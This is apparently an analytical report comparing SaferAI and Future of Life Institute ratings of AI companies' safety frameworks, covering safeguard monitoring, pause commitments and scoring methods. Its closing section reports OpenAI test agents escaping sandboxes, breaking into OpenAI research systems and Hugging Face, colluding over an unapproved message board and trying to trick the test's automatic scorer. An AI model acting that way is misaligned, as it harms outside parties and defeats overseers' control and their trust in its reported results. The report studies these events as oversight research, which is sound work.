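The company should itself monitor its safeguards continuously and explain how confident it is that it would notice a failure. SaferAI also suggests failure mode analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part of a system could break and work out what would follow. In the virus example, the engineers might realize that the filter checks questions only in English and start watching for questions in other languages.

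In their discussion, Stelling and colleagues give Google DeepMind the highest score for its own monitoring, 75%, because it says it may update its safeguards in response to "post-market monitoring". Their full table gives it 50%, the same as Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and the published totals for Google DeepMind match the lower figure. The 75% may be left over from an earlier, more specific version of the company's framework. The 50% score is easier to defend, since Google DeepMind doesn't commit to regular stress tests and says only that it "may" act on what it finds.

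Anthropic's version 2.2 took a better approach. It required the company, before deploying a model under ASL-3, to specify what evidence would show that the system was operating within the accepted range of risk, and to set up regular reviews. If a company decides in advance what counts as a working filter, its staff will find it harder to explain away bad results.

Outside checks are rare. OpenAI got 50% for outside review because it commits to audits of its security but not of its other safeguards. For repeating tests, Anthropic got 50% because it promises to share evaluation materials. OpenAI got 25% because it will bring in outsiders only if it considers this necessary and "high quality third-party testing is available". Half of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on the whole criterion.

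### Escalation and drills

Under criterion 4.1.4, SaferAI wants a detailed description of what the company will do in an incident, including how it will limit the harm and whom it will tell.

NVIDIA got 75% for promising "regular safety drills" to stress-test its emergency plans. A drill could reveal that the engineer on call at night doesn't have permission to switch off the model. Stelling and colleagues give Anthropic and G42 50% in their discussion but 75% in their table. Anthropic commits to developing procedures for pausing training, responding to security incidents and restricting access to models. xAI describes its responses in more detail than many companies, but got 50% because it leaves itself discretion over every step.

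NVIDIA's drills count in its favor under both escalation and risk culture. SaferAI mentions drills in its checklist for risk culture, where NVIDIA also got 75%, but not in its checklist for escalation. A company with a thorough written plan could therefore score well on escalation without ever running a drill.

Google DeepMind says something about monitoring its safeguards but got 0% for escalation. NVIDIA, by contrast, plans to rehearse emergencies but got only 10% for monitoring, so it might not detect one. NVIDIA also releases open models, and it can't withdraw copies that customers have already downloaded.

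### Stopping

If a company can't fix a safeguard, its last option is to pause development or deployment. Under criterion 2.2.4, SaferAI wants the company to promise to do this whenever it can't show that it meets a safeguard threshold, and to stay paused until it can. SaferAI also wants the company to explain how it would pause before the risk became unacceptable and how it would withdraw a released model.

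Stelling and colleagues write that Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI share the highest score, 50%. But their full table gives Meta 75%, Anthropic and xAI 50%, and OpenAI 25%.

The discrepancy changes which company leads SaferAI's risk analysis and evaluation dimension. OpenAI leads Meta 28% to 27% in the main results, which match the 50% scores, but Meta leads OpenAI 30% to 25% in the full table.

Meta has the clearest promise, to stop development if its safeguards fail, so it makes sense that Meta scores higher than OpenAI. But a score of 75% is supposed to mean that only minor gaps remain, and Meta's promise has a large one. It applies only to models that would "uniquely enable" one of Meta's threat scenarios. If criminals could carry out the same attack with a competitor's model, Meta wouldn't have to stop, however much damage its own model could do.

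OpenAI promises to "halt further development" when a model reaches its Critical level, but doesn't address withdrawing a model. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more capable models and mentioned withdrawal as a last resort. It was vaguer about deployment, promising to "act promptly" to reduce the risk.

xAI's 50% is hard to reconcile with SaferAI's rule that discretionary language scores lower than a firm promise. It says that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable".

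A company can also weaken a firm rule by deciding it doesn't apply. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and argued that the threshold didn't apply to a coding model. Model Republic replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater for models that act on their own. SaferAI's checklist for stopping doesn't cover which models a rule applies to.

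#### Who can order a stop

Who makes the final decision also matters. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that reviews risks, or decide without it. SaferAI still gave OpenAI 90% for board oversight, because the board can reverse the leaders' decisions. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, made the final decisions.

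In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) criticized how several companies make deployment decisions. FLI recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its advisory group. It says it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executives, and that Meta's framework gives its board no power over deployment decisions. xAI has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision.

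### How SaferAI marked down revised frameworks

Companies can also weaken these plans by rewriting them. During SaferAI's study, xAI replaced its February 2025 version in August 2025, and Google DeepMind moved from version 2.0 to 3.0. Stelling and colleagues list the changes that lowered the companies' scores, but not by how much. The table shows the changes that matter most when a safeguard fails.

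| Company | Earlier version | Later version | Scores that fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Committed to tests of its safeguards by outside red teams | "May" give outsiders unredacted versions of its publications | Outside checks on safeguards |
| xAI | Would notify law enforcement "immediately" | "May notify" law enforcement | Escalation |
| Google DeepMind | Listed what its monitoring would use, including misuse incidents and continued testing | Refers only to "post-market monitoring" | Monitoring of safeguards |
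| Google DeepMind | Safety cases "will be updated" | Safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary" | Monitoring of safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Named three internal councils | Refers to an "appropriate governance function" | Advice and challenge |
| Google DeepMind | Had no provision for comparing its risk with competitors' | Can use such comparisons to justify deployment | Risk tolerance |

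A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use. If someone gets around a safeguard, the old case may no longer hold. Under version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind would have updated the case by testing the model again and revising its account of the threat. Under version 3.0, someone first has to decide that an update is needed, and the framework no longer names the councils that might make that decision.

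xAI's earlier version included specific capability thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. In August, xAI published the final version, which omitted the thresholds. Without an explanation, readers can't tell whether xAI removed them because of Grok 4.

Stelling and colleagues do not assume bad faith when a company revises its commitments. The company may have learned that it chose a poor threshold, or it may have simplified a public document while improving its internal practice. The researchers recommend that companies publish change logs with their reasons. However, companies earn no credit under any of the 65 criteria for explaining a revision, so a company that quietly weakens a commitment loses as many points as one that explains the same change.

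### The nearest FLI indicators

FLI's evidence on failed safeguards is spread over four indicators in four domains.

The **Risk Treatment** indicator, in the Safety Frameworks domain, is closest to SaferAI's approach. It covers security, safeguards against misuse, evidence that models are safe, and continued monitoring. Like the other indicators, it has no published grade of its own.

**Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions**, part of the Existential Safety domain, covers the technical controls a company uses to detect and prevent misaligned behavior (behavior that conflicts with the developers' intentions) when staff use a model internally. A plan to withdraw a public model doesn't help much if the model causes harm before release. FLI credits Google DeepMind for its monitoring commitments and Z.ai for some measures against threats from internal use, but reviewers gave them a D and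 an F, respectively, for the domain. One reviewer objected to relying on methods that look for problems inside a model because "detection is not prevention".

That objection is too strong if the company can act on what it detects. A monitor that blocks a model's harmful action before it takes effect prevents harm. But a company that finds the problem in a weekly review of its logs may be too late, and without an escalation plan, even quick detection could achieve nothing.

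FLI's Serious Incident Reporting and Government Notifications indicator, under Information Sharing, covers companies' promises and track records. It overlaps with SaferAI's escalation criterion, which also includes information sharing. One of FLI's main recommendations to OpenAI is to commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold.

**Major Safety Incidents and Response**, a new indicator in the Current Harms domain, judges companies on how they have responded to serious incidents rather than on their plans. FLI's staff compile publicly reported incidents in which a company's products caused, or could have caused, serious harm, and reviewers consider how the company responded to each one.

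For example, reviewers thought Alibaba Cloud had "properly addressed" an incident in which one of its models took actions without permission. They criticized xAI over reports that people had used Grok to create sexual images, including images of minors. For OpenAI, they pointed to a lawsuit by the family of Adam Raine, which alleges that the company removed safeguards over time. One difficulty with this indicator is that reviewers have to grade companies before courts have settled the facts in cases like this.

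A company could score well on this indicator without a written plan, or score badly despite an excellent one. It could also score well because nobody had reported its failures. Incidents later in the summer of 2026 came after FLI's cutoff for evidence.

If reviewers gave equal weight to every indicator in a domain, these four indicators would make up about 12% of FLI's overall grade. SaferAI's criteria in the first table have a similar weight, about 13%, but FLI's share includes much that has little to do with failure, such as which safeguards a company uses.

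### The dispute over pause commitments

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the best-known plan for a safeguard failure, its promise to pause training if its safety work fell behind. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which said the company's system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy no longer commits the company to pausing even if competitors do not.

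According to GovAI, Anthropic didn't lower any of its existing safeguards, but it now presents some of the more demanding future ones, such as RAND's Security Level 4, as recommendations for the whole industry. It also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports, which assess the company's overall risk in more depth than a system card.

#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them. If it stopped alone, it might fall behind less careful competitors, which it thinks would be bad for safety.

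Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic published a longer defense in February. Stelling and colleagues cite him for the argument that flexibility is valuable while the field is young, and that overly rigid commitments can distort how a company assesses risk. This could happen when staff decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. They have a strong reason to find the evidence inconclusive if a yes means the company must stop training, and may be more willing to say yes if the company must instead publish an honest account of the danger.

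This is a real problem, but a company could address it without removing the pause. It could let an outside body decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, or give the decision to staff whose pay doesn't depend on the release. SaferAI's criteria on outside evaluation and independent oversight support this general approach.

The argument about competitors depends on what they would do during a pause. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models and each has a 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. If these chances are independent, the total risk is about 9.6% per year. If one company pauses and the others carry on as before, the risk falls to about 7.8%. But if the pause leads one of the others to rush, doubling its chance to 4%, the total returns to about 9.6%. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and a company that wants to keep going has an incentive to believe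 that a pause would make others rush.

Anthropic's own account of the old policy gives its critics some support, since it describes competitors following Anthropic's lead. In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that the policy had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months, and that the company had put its ASL-3 safeguards in place in May 2025. Anthropic could fairly answer that publishing a framework is a much smaller sacrifice than halting a training run, so competitors' willingness to copy the first is weak evidence that they would copy the second.

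#### The reviewers' criticism

FLI's reviewers were unconvinced. One wrote that Anthropic had "undermined safety frameworks across the board" by replacing a promise to pause unilaterally with "consideration" of a pause that depends on competitors.

Reviewers also criticized three other companies. One noted that OpenAI's updated framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behavior. Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta had also backslid. The Future of Life Institute recommends that Anthropic and Google DeepMind reverse these changes, but its main recommendations to OpenAI and Meta don't mention pausing.

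Reviewers worried most about the combined effect of these conditions. If each company can relax its rules when another does, one careless developer could give all of them permission, and each could describe its own decision as reasonable. However, Anthropic's clause about less careful competitors predates version 3.0. It was already in version 2.2, where Anthropic promised that if it used the clause, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. The old pause commitment was therefore less absolute than some of the criticism suggests.

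Companies have meanwhile become more willing to endorse a joint pause. FLI reports that Anthropic and OpenAI announced support for the option to slow or pause frontier development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But these proposals would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the US and China, stopped at the same time on identical, verifiable terms. They also don't settle what would trigger the pause, what would end it, or who would decide, and they don't cover what a single company should do if its filter fails.

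Model Republic calls Anthropic's case the most important it discusses because the case shows a kind of failure that current laws can't address. A company that removes a commitment before acting against it doesn't violate it, so California's fines, for example, wouldn't apply. Legislators could require notice before a company weakens its framework, which would at least give regulators and the public time to object.

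#### What the change costs in SaferAI's ratings

The March 2026 paper scores Anthropic's version 2.2, so its 50% for putting development on hold applies to the old promise. Stelling and colleagues mention version 3 only in their discussion, where they contrast Anthropic's public explanation of its changes with the unexplained revisions by xAI and Google DeepMind. SaferAI's July 2026 update came after the change to version 3.

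Under the paper's method, dropping the pause would directly lower Anthropic's overall score by at most about 1.6 percentage points, because criterion 2.2.4 makes up 3.25% of that score and Anthropic's rating on it could only fall from 50% to 0%. That would take Anthropic from 34% to about 32%, just behind OpenAI's 33%. Anthropic could regain some of this if its new Risk Reports scored well on transparency, or lose more if SaferAI decided that it was weaker for Anthropic to recommend Security Level 4 to the whole industry than to require it of itself.

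In FLI's July 2026 Index, Anthropic kept the highest grade for safety frameworks, a B-, despite the reviewers' criticism.

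## Why do the ratings place the same company differently?

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) both rate Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI. Both put Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI last of the five. The order differs only in the middle, where SaferAI ranks Meta just above Google DeepMind and FLI ranks it well below.

| Company | SaferAI overall, March 2026 | FLI Safety Frameworks, July 2026 | FLI overall, July 2026 |
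|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | 2.28 (C) |
| G42 | 24% | Not rated | Not rated |
| Meta | 21% | C- | 1.32 (D+) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | 2.01 (C) |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not rated | Not rated |
| Amazon | 18% | Not rated | Not rated |
| xAI | 16% | D | 0.65 (F) |
| NVIDIA | 16% | Not rated | Not rated |
| Magic | 11% | Not rated | Not rated |
| Naver | 10% | Not rated | Not rated |
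| Cohere | 8% | Not rated | Not rated |
| Z.ai | Not rated | D- | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not rated | D- | 0.87 (D-) |
| DeepSeek | Not rated | F | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | Not rated | F | 0.33 (F) |

The SaferAI column comes from the paper by Stelling and colleagues, so it predates SaferAI's July 2026 update. The paper's appendix has a second set of totals, which are a point higher for five companies, including Anthropic and Meta.

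The ratings differ more on the gaps between companies than on their order. xAI's SaferAI score is four-fifths of Google DeepMind's, but its overall FLI score is only a third of Google DeepMind's. AI Lab Watch puts Meta much further behind, with 5% overall to Google DeepMind's 20%, according to Stelling and colleagues. The press account of the UC Berkeley assessment gives no scores, so that assessment can't be included in this comparison.

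The raters read different versions of some policies, which could explain some of their disagreements, but not the one about Google DeepMind and Meta. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, for example, while reviewers for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) saw version 3.0. FLI's December 2025 edition is closer in time to SaferAI's assessment, so it makes a fairer comparison. In that edition, FLI gave Google DeepMind a C+ for its safety framework and gave Meta and xAI a D+ each, which is a bigger gap between Google DeepMind and Meta than in July 2026.

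### Meta and Google DeepMind

Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each rating measures. SaferAI scores the explicit commitments in a company's framework, and Meta commits to more risk modelling and more detailed monitoring after release than Google DeepMind does. Other raters also consider things like safety research and model cards, where Google DeepMind has more to show.

The four SaferAI dimensions show how small Meta's advantage is.

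| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |

Meta leads Google DeepMind by one point on risk identification, six on risk analysis and four on governance, and trails by seven on risk treatment. SaferAI gives each dimension a weight of 25%, so Meta leads by one point overall. If SaferAI gave risk treatment more than about 34% and split the rest evenly, Google DeepMind would score higher.

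Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is just as fragile. OpenAI scores higher on risk identification and risk analysis, and Anthropic makes up the difference mostly on governance. If governance had a weight below about 19%, OpenAI would come first. Stelling and colleagues weight the dimensions equally, which is a sensible default, but they have no evidence that governance reduces risk exactly as much as safeguards do.

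Google DeepMind and Meta nearly tie on risk identification because two large differences cancel out. Google DeepMind scored 75% for covering the main risks in the research literature, while Meta scored 25%. On risk modelling, Meta scored 41% and Google DeepMind 13%. Meta publishes a scenario for each catastrophic outcome it wants to prevent, along with the abilities that would make the scenario possible.

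FLI's reviewers noticed the same strengths and weaknesses as SaferAI. The Future of Life Institute says they recognized Meta's "strong threat modeling" but thought its framework inadequate on chemical and biological risks. They also credited Google DeepMind for matching its security measures to RAND's levels, which earned it one of its better scores from SaferAI. The two raters mostly agree on what the frameworks contain but disagree on how much each part should count.

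The reviewers have a good argument against weighted averages. If a company gives an excellent account of how a model could help hackers and a poor one of how it could help someone make a pathogen, the excellent account doesn't protect anybody from the pathogen. In a weighted average, though, it can offset the poor one. SaferAI's method does have the advantage that readers can see this trade-off and recalculate the score with other weights, which they can't do with a letter grade.

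#### Why FLI's overall gap is so large

In FLI's July 2026 Index, Meta's overall score was 0.69 below Google DeepMind's, but very little of that gap came from safety frameworks. The two companies' grades in that domain were a C and a C-. A C starts at 2.0 and a C- at 1.7, so their domain scores were less than 0.6 apart. Averaged over six domains, that difference accounts for less than 0.1 of the overall gap.

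The rest of the difference comes from subjects that SaferAI doesn't score and that have no bearing on whether Meta's framework has good thresholds. Google DeepMind got a B- for Information Sharing and a C for Current Harms, while Meta got a D+ and a D-. One reviewer called Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues" and mentioned a $375 million jury finding. Reviewers also marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

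AI Lab Watch scored companies partly on whether they plan for dangerous abilities arriving soon and for safety turning out to be difficult. In Stein-Perlman's July 2025 scorecard, Google DeepMind scored highest in this category with 26%, Anthropic got 14%, and Meta, OpenAI and xAI got 0%. A company can publish detailed threat scenarios without publishing any plan of this kind, so Meta's 5% from AI Lab Watch and 21% from SaferAI can both be fair.

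### xAI

SaferAI gave xAI and Google DeepMind the same score for risk identification, 22%. Known risks and risk modelling each make up 40% of that dimension, and the search for unknown risks makes up the other 20%:

- **xAI:** 0.40 × 25% + 0.20 × 0% + 0.40 × 31% = 22.4%
- **Google DeepMind:** 0.40 × 43% + 0.20 × 0% + 0.40 × 13% = 22.4%

xAI earned most of its score by describing five steps through which someone could use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon. Stelling and colleagues call this the leading practice in the industry. Google DeepMind earned most of its score by covering more kinds of risk. Neither company got anything for unknown risks.

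xAI and Google DeepMind also tied on risk analysis, at 21%. xAI scored four points lower overall because it got 5% on risk treatment, compared with Google DeepMind's 27%. On security, for example, xAI says only that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards", so it scored 0% for the containment criteria as a group.

The raters do disagree on governance. SaferAI scored xAI above Google DeepMind, 16% to 11%. FLI's reviewers criticized Google DeepMind for unclear decision-making authority and a lack of audits, but they were harsher about xAI, which they said lacks any advisory, audit or oversight body. SaferAI's governance dimension also includes risk culture and escalation, and xAI scored 50% on both. A reviewer who mainly wants to know whether anyone at the company can stop a release would give little credit for staff surveys.

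The reviewers also thought xAI's thresholds were "effectively non-binding", because no procedure connects a crossed threshold to a decision about release. This kind of flaw could make the rest of a framework useless. xAI might correctly identify and test for the five steps to a weapon, find that its model helps with all five, and release the model anyway. In SaferAI's average, the flaw lowers the scores on a few criteria but doesn't reduce the credit for risk modelling.

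To see how much the method of combining scores matters, suppose each framework were scored only by its weakest dimension. OpenAI would lead with 28%, followed by Anthropic with 21%, Meta with 15%, Google DeepMind with 11% and xAI with 5%. xAI's score would be a little under half of Google DeepMind's, about the same ratio as FLI's letter grades for the two frameworks imply (a D counts as 1.0 and a C as 2.0). Since FLI keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders can't tell whether its reviewers reasoned this way. The rule would also be too harsh, since it would ignore any improvement outside the weakest dimension.

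### Grades for companies without a framework

If SaferAI scored Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have no safety framework, they would get 0% on all 65 criteria. FLI gave both a D-.

The Future of Life Institute's safety framework grades for Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have risen over time. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, got an F in July 2025 and a D- in December 2025. Alibaba Cloud got an F in December 2025, and by July 2026 both companies had a D-. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments and still got an F, which suggests that signing alone isn't enough for a passing grade.

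The safety teams that earned the two companies some credit may well do more good than a thin document, so it makes sense to reward them somewhere in the Index. But a reader who sees D- for Z.ai and D for xAI would probably assume that Z.ai has a slightly worse framework than xAI, when Z.ai has none.

The generous grading doesn't change which company scores higher overall. A D- covers scores from 0.7 up to 1.0, so it added between 0.12 and 0.17 to Z.ai's overall score. With an F worth nothing, Z.ai would still have scored at least 0.71, above xAI's 0.65. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored higher than xAI overall mainly because of Current Harms, where both got a C- and xAI got an F.

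### How much the three practices count

SaferAI's published weights make it possible to work out how much of a company's score depends on unknown risks, safety margins and plans for safeguard failure. The search for unknown risks before release is 20% of risk identification, which is 25% of the total:

0.25 × 0.20 = 5%

The policy on putting development on hold is 20% of the part of risk analysis that deals with thresholds, and that part is 65% of its dimension:

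0.25 × 0.65 × 0.20 = 3.25%

The four criteria that most affect safety margins make up 6.75% of the total, and the criteria on safeguard failure, including the hold policy, make up about 13.35%. Adding the search for unknown risks brings the sum to about 25%.

The share would be larger under a wider definition of unknown risks. SaferAI gives another 5% to explaining why a company leaves known risks off its list, as much as it gives to searching for new ones. Using red-team findings in risk models is worth 0.6%, and looking for new risks after release is worth at most 2.5%. Including all of these would bring the total to about a third.

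The next table shows how many of the 25 points each company earned, using the narrower definition and the scores in the paper's appendix. All five companies scored zero on the search for unknown risks, so their points come from the other two subjects. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Company | Margins (out of 6.75) | Safeguard failure (out of 13.35) | All three subjects (out of 25.1) | Share of available points |
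|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 5.8 | 8.9 | 35% |
| OpenAI | 2.4 | 4.6 | 7.0 | 28% |
| Meta | 1.8 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 24% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 17% |
| xAI | 0.3 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 12% |

The order is the same as in SaferAI's overall scores, but OpenAI, which trails Anthropic by only a point overall, does noticeably worse here. It scored zero for testing frequency and, in the appendix, only 25% for its hold policy.

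In the paper's main results, Meta ranks above Google DeepMind because of the score for its hold policy. Meta got 50% for the policy and Google DeepMind got 10%, a difference that accounts for 1.3 points, while Meta's overall lead was 1.0. If Meta had also got 10%, it would have finished about a third of a point behind. The appendix gives Meta 75% for the policy and a larger overall lead. On those figures, Meta would have stayed ahead by less than half a point even if it had got 10% for the policy.

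#### Leading with a zero

Anthropic leads SaferAI's ratings despite scoring 0% on the search for unknown risks before release. That search counts for 5% of the total, so a company could score 0% on it and still get 95% overall. A company that did an exemplary search but had nothing else in its framework would get 5% and rank below Cohere.

The weight is still large enough to change the order of companies with close scores. If OpenAI had kept its old workstream for spotting new kinds of risk and earned 35% on this criterion, its overall score would have risen by 1.75 points to 35%, ahead of Anthropic, so OpenAI may have lost first place by deleting the workstream. A company that cared about its ranking could gain more from a page on open-ended red teaming than from many smaller improvements, and it would have little competition on this criterion.

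The 5% weight for searching for unknown risks may be too low, even though it is more than three times the average for a criterion, which is about 1.5%. Stelling and colleagues describe the failure to look for unknown risks as one of three main weaknesses across the industry. If a company doesn't know about a danger, it has no threshold for it, no safeguard against it and no plan for when the safeguard fails. That would be an argument for a higher weight, or for capping the total score of companies that don't search at all. The problem with a cap is that SaferAI would currently have to apply it to every company.

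#### Why FLI's share has no fixed value

FLI's reviewers choose their own weights within a domain, so no one can calculate the exact weight of unknown risks in FLI's grades, only a range.

If a reviewer followed SaferAI's weights exactly, the search for unknown risks would make up 5% of the Safety Frameworks grade. That domain is a sixth of the overall grade, so the search would count for about 0.8% overall, and the hold policy for about 0.5%. If a company went from an F to an A on the search, the reviewer's score for its framework would rise by 0.2. A B and a B+ are 0.3 apart, so the letter grade might not change.

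Suppose another reviewer considers a pause commitment essential to any framework. That reviewer could lower the whole domain grade from a B to a D because the commitment is missing. If five reviewers graded the domain, the average would fall by 0.4 and the company's overall score by about 0.07.

Anthropic's grades show how hard it is to detect these effects from outside. Its safety framework got a C in July 2025, when its policy still included the promise to pause, and a B- in July 2026, after version 3.0 had dropped the promise. The reviewers may have thought that Anthropic's additions to the policy outweighed the loss, or a different mix of reviewers may have been more generous. FLI's published comments don't explain the change.

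### Do the raters disagree about the three practices themselves?

The two raters mostly agree on unknown risks. Both credit Meta's expert workshops, though under different headings, and neither claims that Meta searches each model for such risks before launch.

Neither has an item for safety margins, so they can't disagree about whose are wider.

The ratings differ on pause commitments. In SaferAI's appendix, Meta's are the best of the twelve companies and Google DeepMind's are among the weakest, while FLI's reviewers criticized both companies for retreating from earlier promises.

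The ratings differ partly because SaferAI scores what a framework promises now, while the reviewers also considered what the company used to promise. If one company has always had a mediocre pause policy and another has just weakened an excellent one to the same level, SaferAI would give them the same score. A reviewer might reasonably trust the second company less, because it has shown that it can drop its promises when they become inconvenient. Another reviewer might prefer the second company because it at least took pausing seriously once.

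Meta may also have changed its promise after SaferAI scored it. The Future of Life Institute says that Meta has published an updated framework and that one reviewer thought it had backslid on pausing. If so, Meta's March 2026 score includes credit for wording it no longer uses. Meta ranks above Google DeepMind largely because of that wording, so scoring the newer framework could change SaferAI's order.

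Both raters criticize clauses that tie a company's standards to its competitors' as a serious problem, but they give these clauses too little weight to affect the ranking. Anthropic and OpenAI both have one and still come first and second in both ratings.

### How independent are the two ratings?

FLI and SaferAI rank the five companies almost identically, differing only in the order of one neighbouring pair. Of the 120 ways to order five companies, only five are at least this close to SaferAI's order, so two raters who ranked at random would agree at least this closely about 4% of the time. The agreement probably isn't luck, but it doesn't necessarily confirm either ranking, because it could come from shared evidence as easily as from two separate investigations that reached similar answers.

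Besides using SaferAI's structure and evidence for its Safety Frameworks domain, FLI printed SaferAI's percentages in its July 2025 sheets. FLI now leaves all scoring to its reviewers.

The July 2025 grades closely resembled a simplified version of SaferAI's ratings. Anthropic and OpenAI both got a C, and Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta all got a D+. MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) reported that SaferAI gave Anthropic 35% that month and gave Meta 22%, up from 14% the year before. A year later the five companies had five different grades. This is consistent with reviewers relying less on SaferAI's numbers, but it isn't strong evidence because the panel and the frameworks also changed.

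MLex covered the two sets of results in a single summary, as the findings of two monitoring bodies. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter issue *AI safety report cards are out. How did the major companies do?* also presented them together, announcing the Index results and SaferAI's ratings to more than 44,000 subscribers. A reader of either could easily think that two separate investigations had found the same thing.

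SaferAI's and FLI's ratings can share mistakes because they share evidence. If SaferAI's researchers overlooked a useful passage in a company's framework, the passage might also be missing from the material FLI's reviewers read. A reviewer could still find it by reading the framework, but a volunteer grading nine companies may not read every framework in full. FLI may also have inherited gaps in SaferAI's structure, such as the missing item for safety margins, so both ratings could miss the same weakness in every company.

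The dependence directly affects only one of FLI's six domains. Anthropic also leads four of the others, and OpenAI leads Risk Assessment. Those domains rely on other evidence, including benchmarks, whistleblowing policies and companies' answers to FLI's survey. They are better independent evidence that Anthropic takes safety more seriously than its rivals, but they aren't evidence about the quality of its framework. AI Lab Watch isn't a fully separate third rating either, because FLI uses Stein-Perlman's list of safety research for part of Existential Safety.

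Disagreements between the two ratings are more informative because FLI's reviewers started from much of the same material as SaferAI. A large difference over a framework is therefore unlikely to mean that one rater overlooked something. It more likely comes from different weights, a newer version of the framework, or something the reviewers knew about the company's conduct. Independent confirmation would require someone to score the same frameworks without seeing SaferAI's criteria or evidence.

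#### SaferAI and G42

SaferAI has a conflict of interest with G42 because it helped write the company's framework and then scored it. G42 ranked above Meta and Google DeepMind, which are much larger developers.

SaferAI's researchers may have been lenient with G42's framework because their organisation had helped to write it. Even if they were fair, that help could have raised G42's score, because an adviser who knows what SaferAI thinks a good framework should include will probably suggest those things. G42 would then score well partly because its framework resembles the rubric, while a company that had reduced the same risks in another way would score worse.

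G42's scores give some support to both sides. It got 90% for its written security thresholds, the highest score of any company, and 38% for governance, second only to Anthropic. Governance is also where a company can most easily raise its score by writing policies, since it can copy committee structures and reporting lines from other industries. But G42 got only 18% for risk analysis and 0% for showing in advance that its misuse safeguards would work, which suggests that SaferAI was not trying to flatter it.

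Only a fairly large error would change G42's position. It leads Meta by three points overall, which equals 12 points in a single dimension. For example, the two companies would be level if G42's governance score were 26% instead of 38%.

Readers can check G42's scores against the quotations and reasoning that SaferAI publishes, but they have no second rating to compare them with, because FLI and AI Lab Watch don't cover G42. SaferAI could easily reduce doubt about these scores by asking an outsider to score G42's framework without seeing SaferAI's.

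## Do the scores tell us how companies behave?

The two ratings draw on much of the same material, so comparing them with what the companies have done is a better check than comparing them with each other. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card in July 2025, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. SaferAI scores only the written promise, so the omission did not lower xAI's score.

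Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) do look at model cards. Five months after the Grok 4 release, FLI's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) still gave xAI a C for Information Sharing, the same grade as Google DeepMind. xAI had answered FLI's survey for that edition, which counts in its favor in that domain. By July 2026 it had stopped answering, and its grade was a D.

FLI's press release for the December edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), made a broader claim. Its headline compares what companies do with what they promised, but most of the text compares their practices with "emerging global standards" and attributes the shortfall to uneven depth, specificity and quality of implementation. These are different failures, because a company that promised little and did little would fall short of global standards while keeping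 its promises.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". It was referring to Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, whose leaders' reassuring public statements didn't match the companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. This is a problem for any grade that depends heavily on safety frameworks, since a framework is a set of stated commitments.

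Two sets of incidents that became public in the summer of 2026 give a more detailed picture. Neither rating could have taken them into account, since SaferAI's paper dates from March and FLI stopped collecting evidence on June 3. Neither the raters nor the companies made the comparisons below between the incidents and the scores.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. It ran the tests in sandboxes, which are isolated computers that limit what a model can reach, and left off some of the safeguards that protect its public products so it could see the models' full abilities. AI agents, which are models that work through many steps on their own, escaped the sandboxes. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident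 and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot".

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, sent three people to investigate, who spent a total of six days at OpenAI without payment (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents, of which there were about 1,200 according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), were supposed to work separately but used an unapproved message board to help each other cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Judging by the reasoning they wrote out, their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

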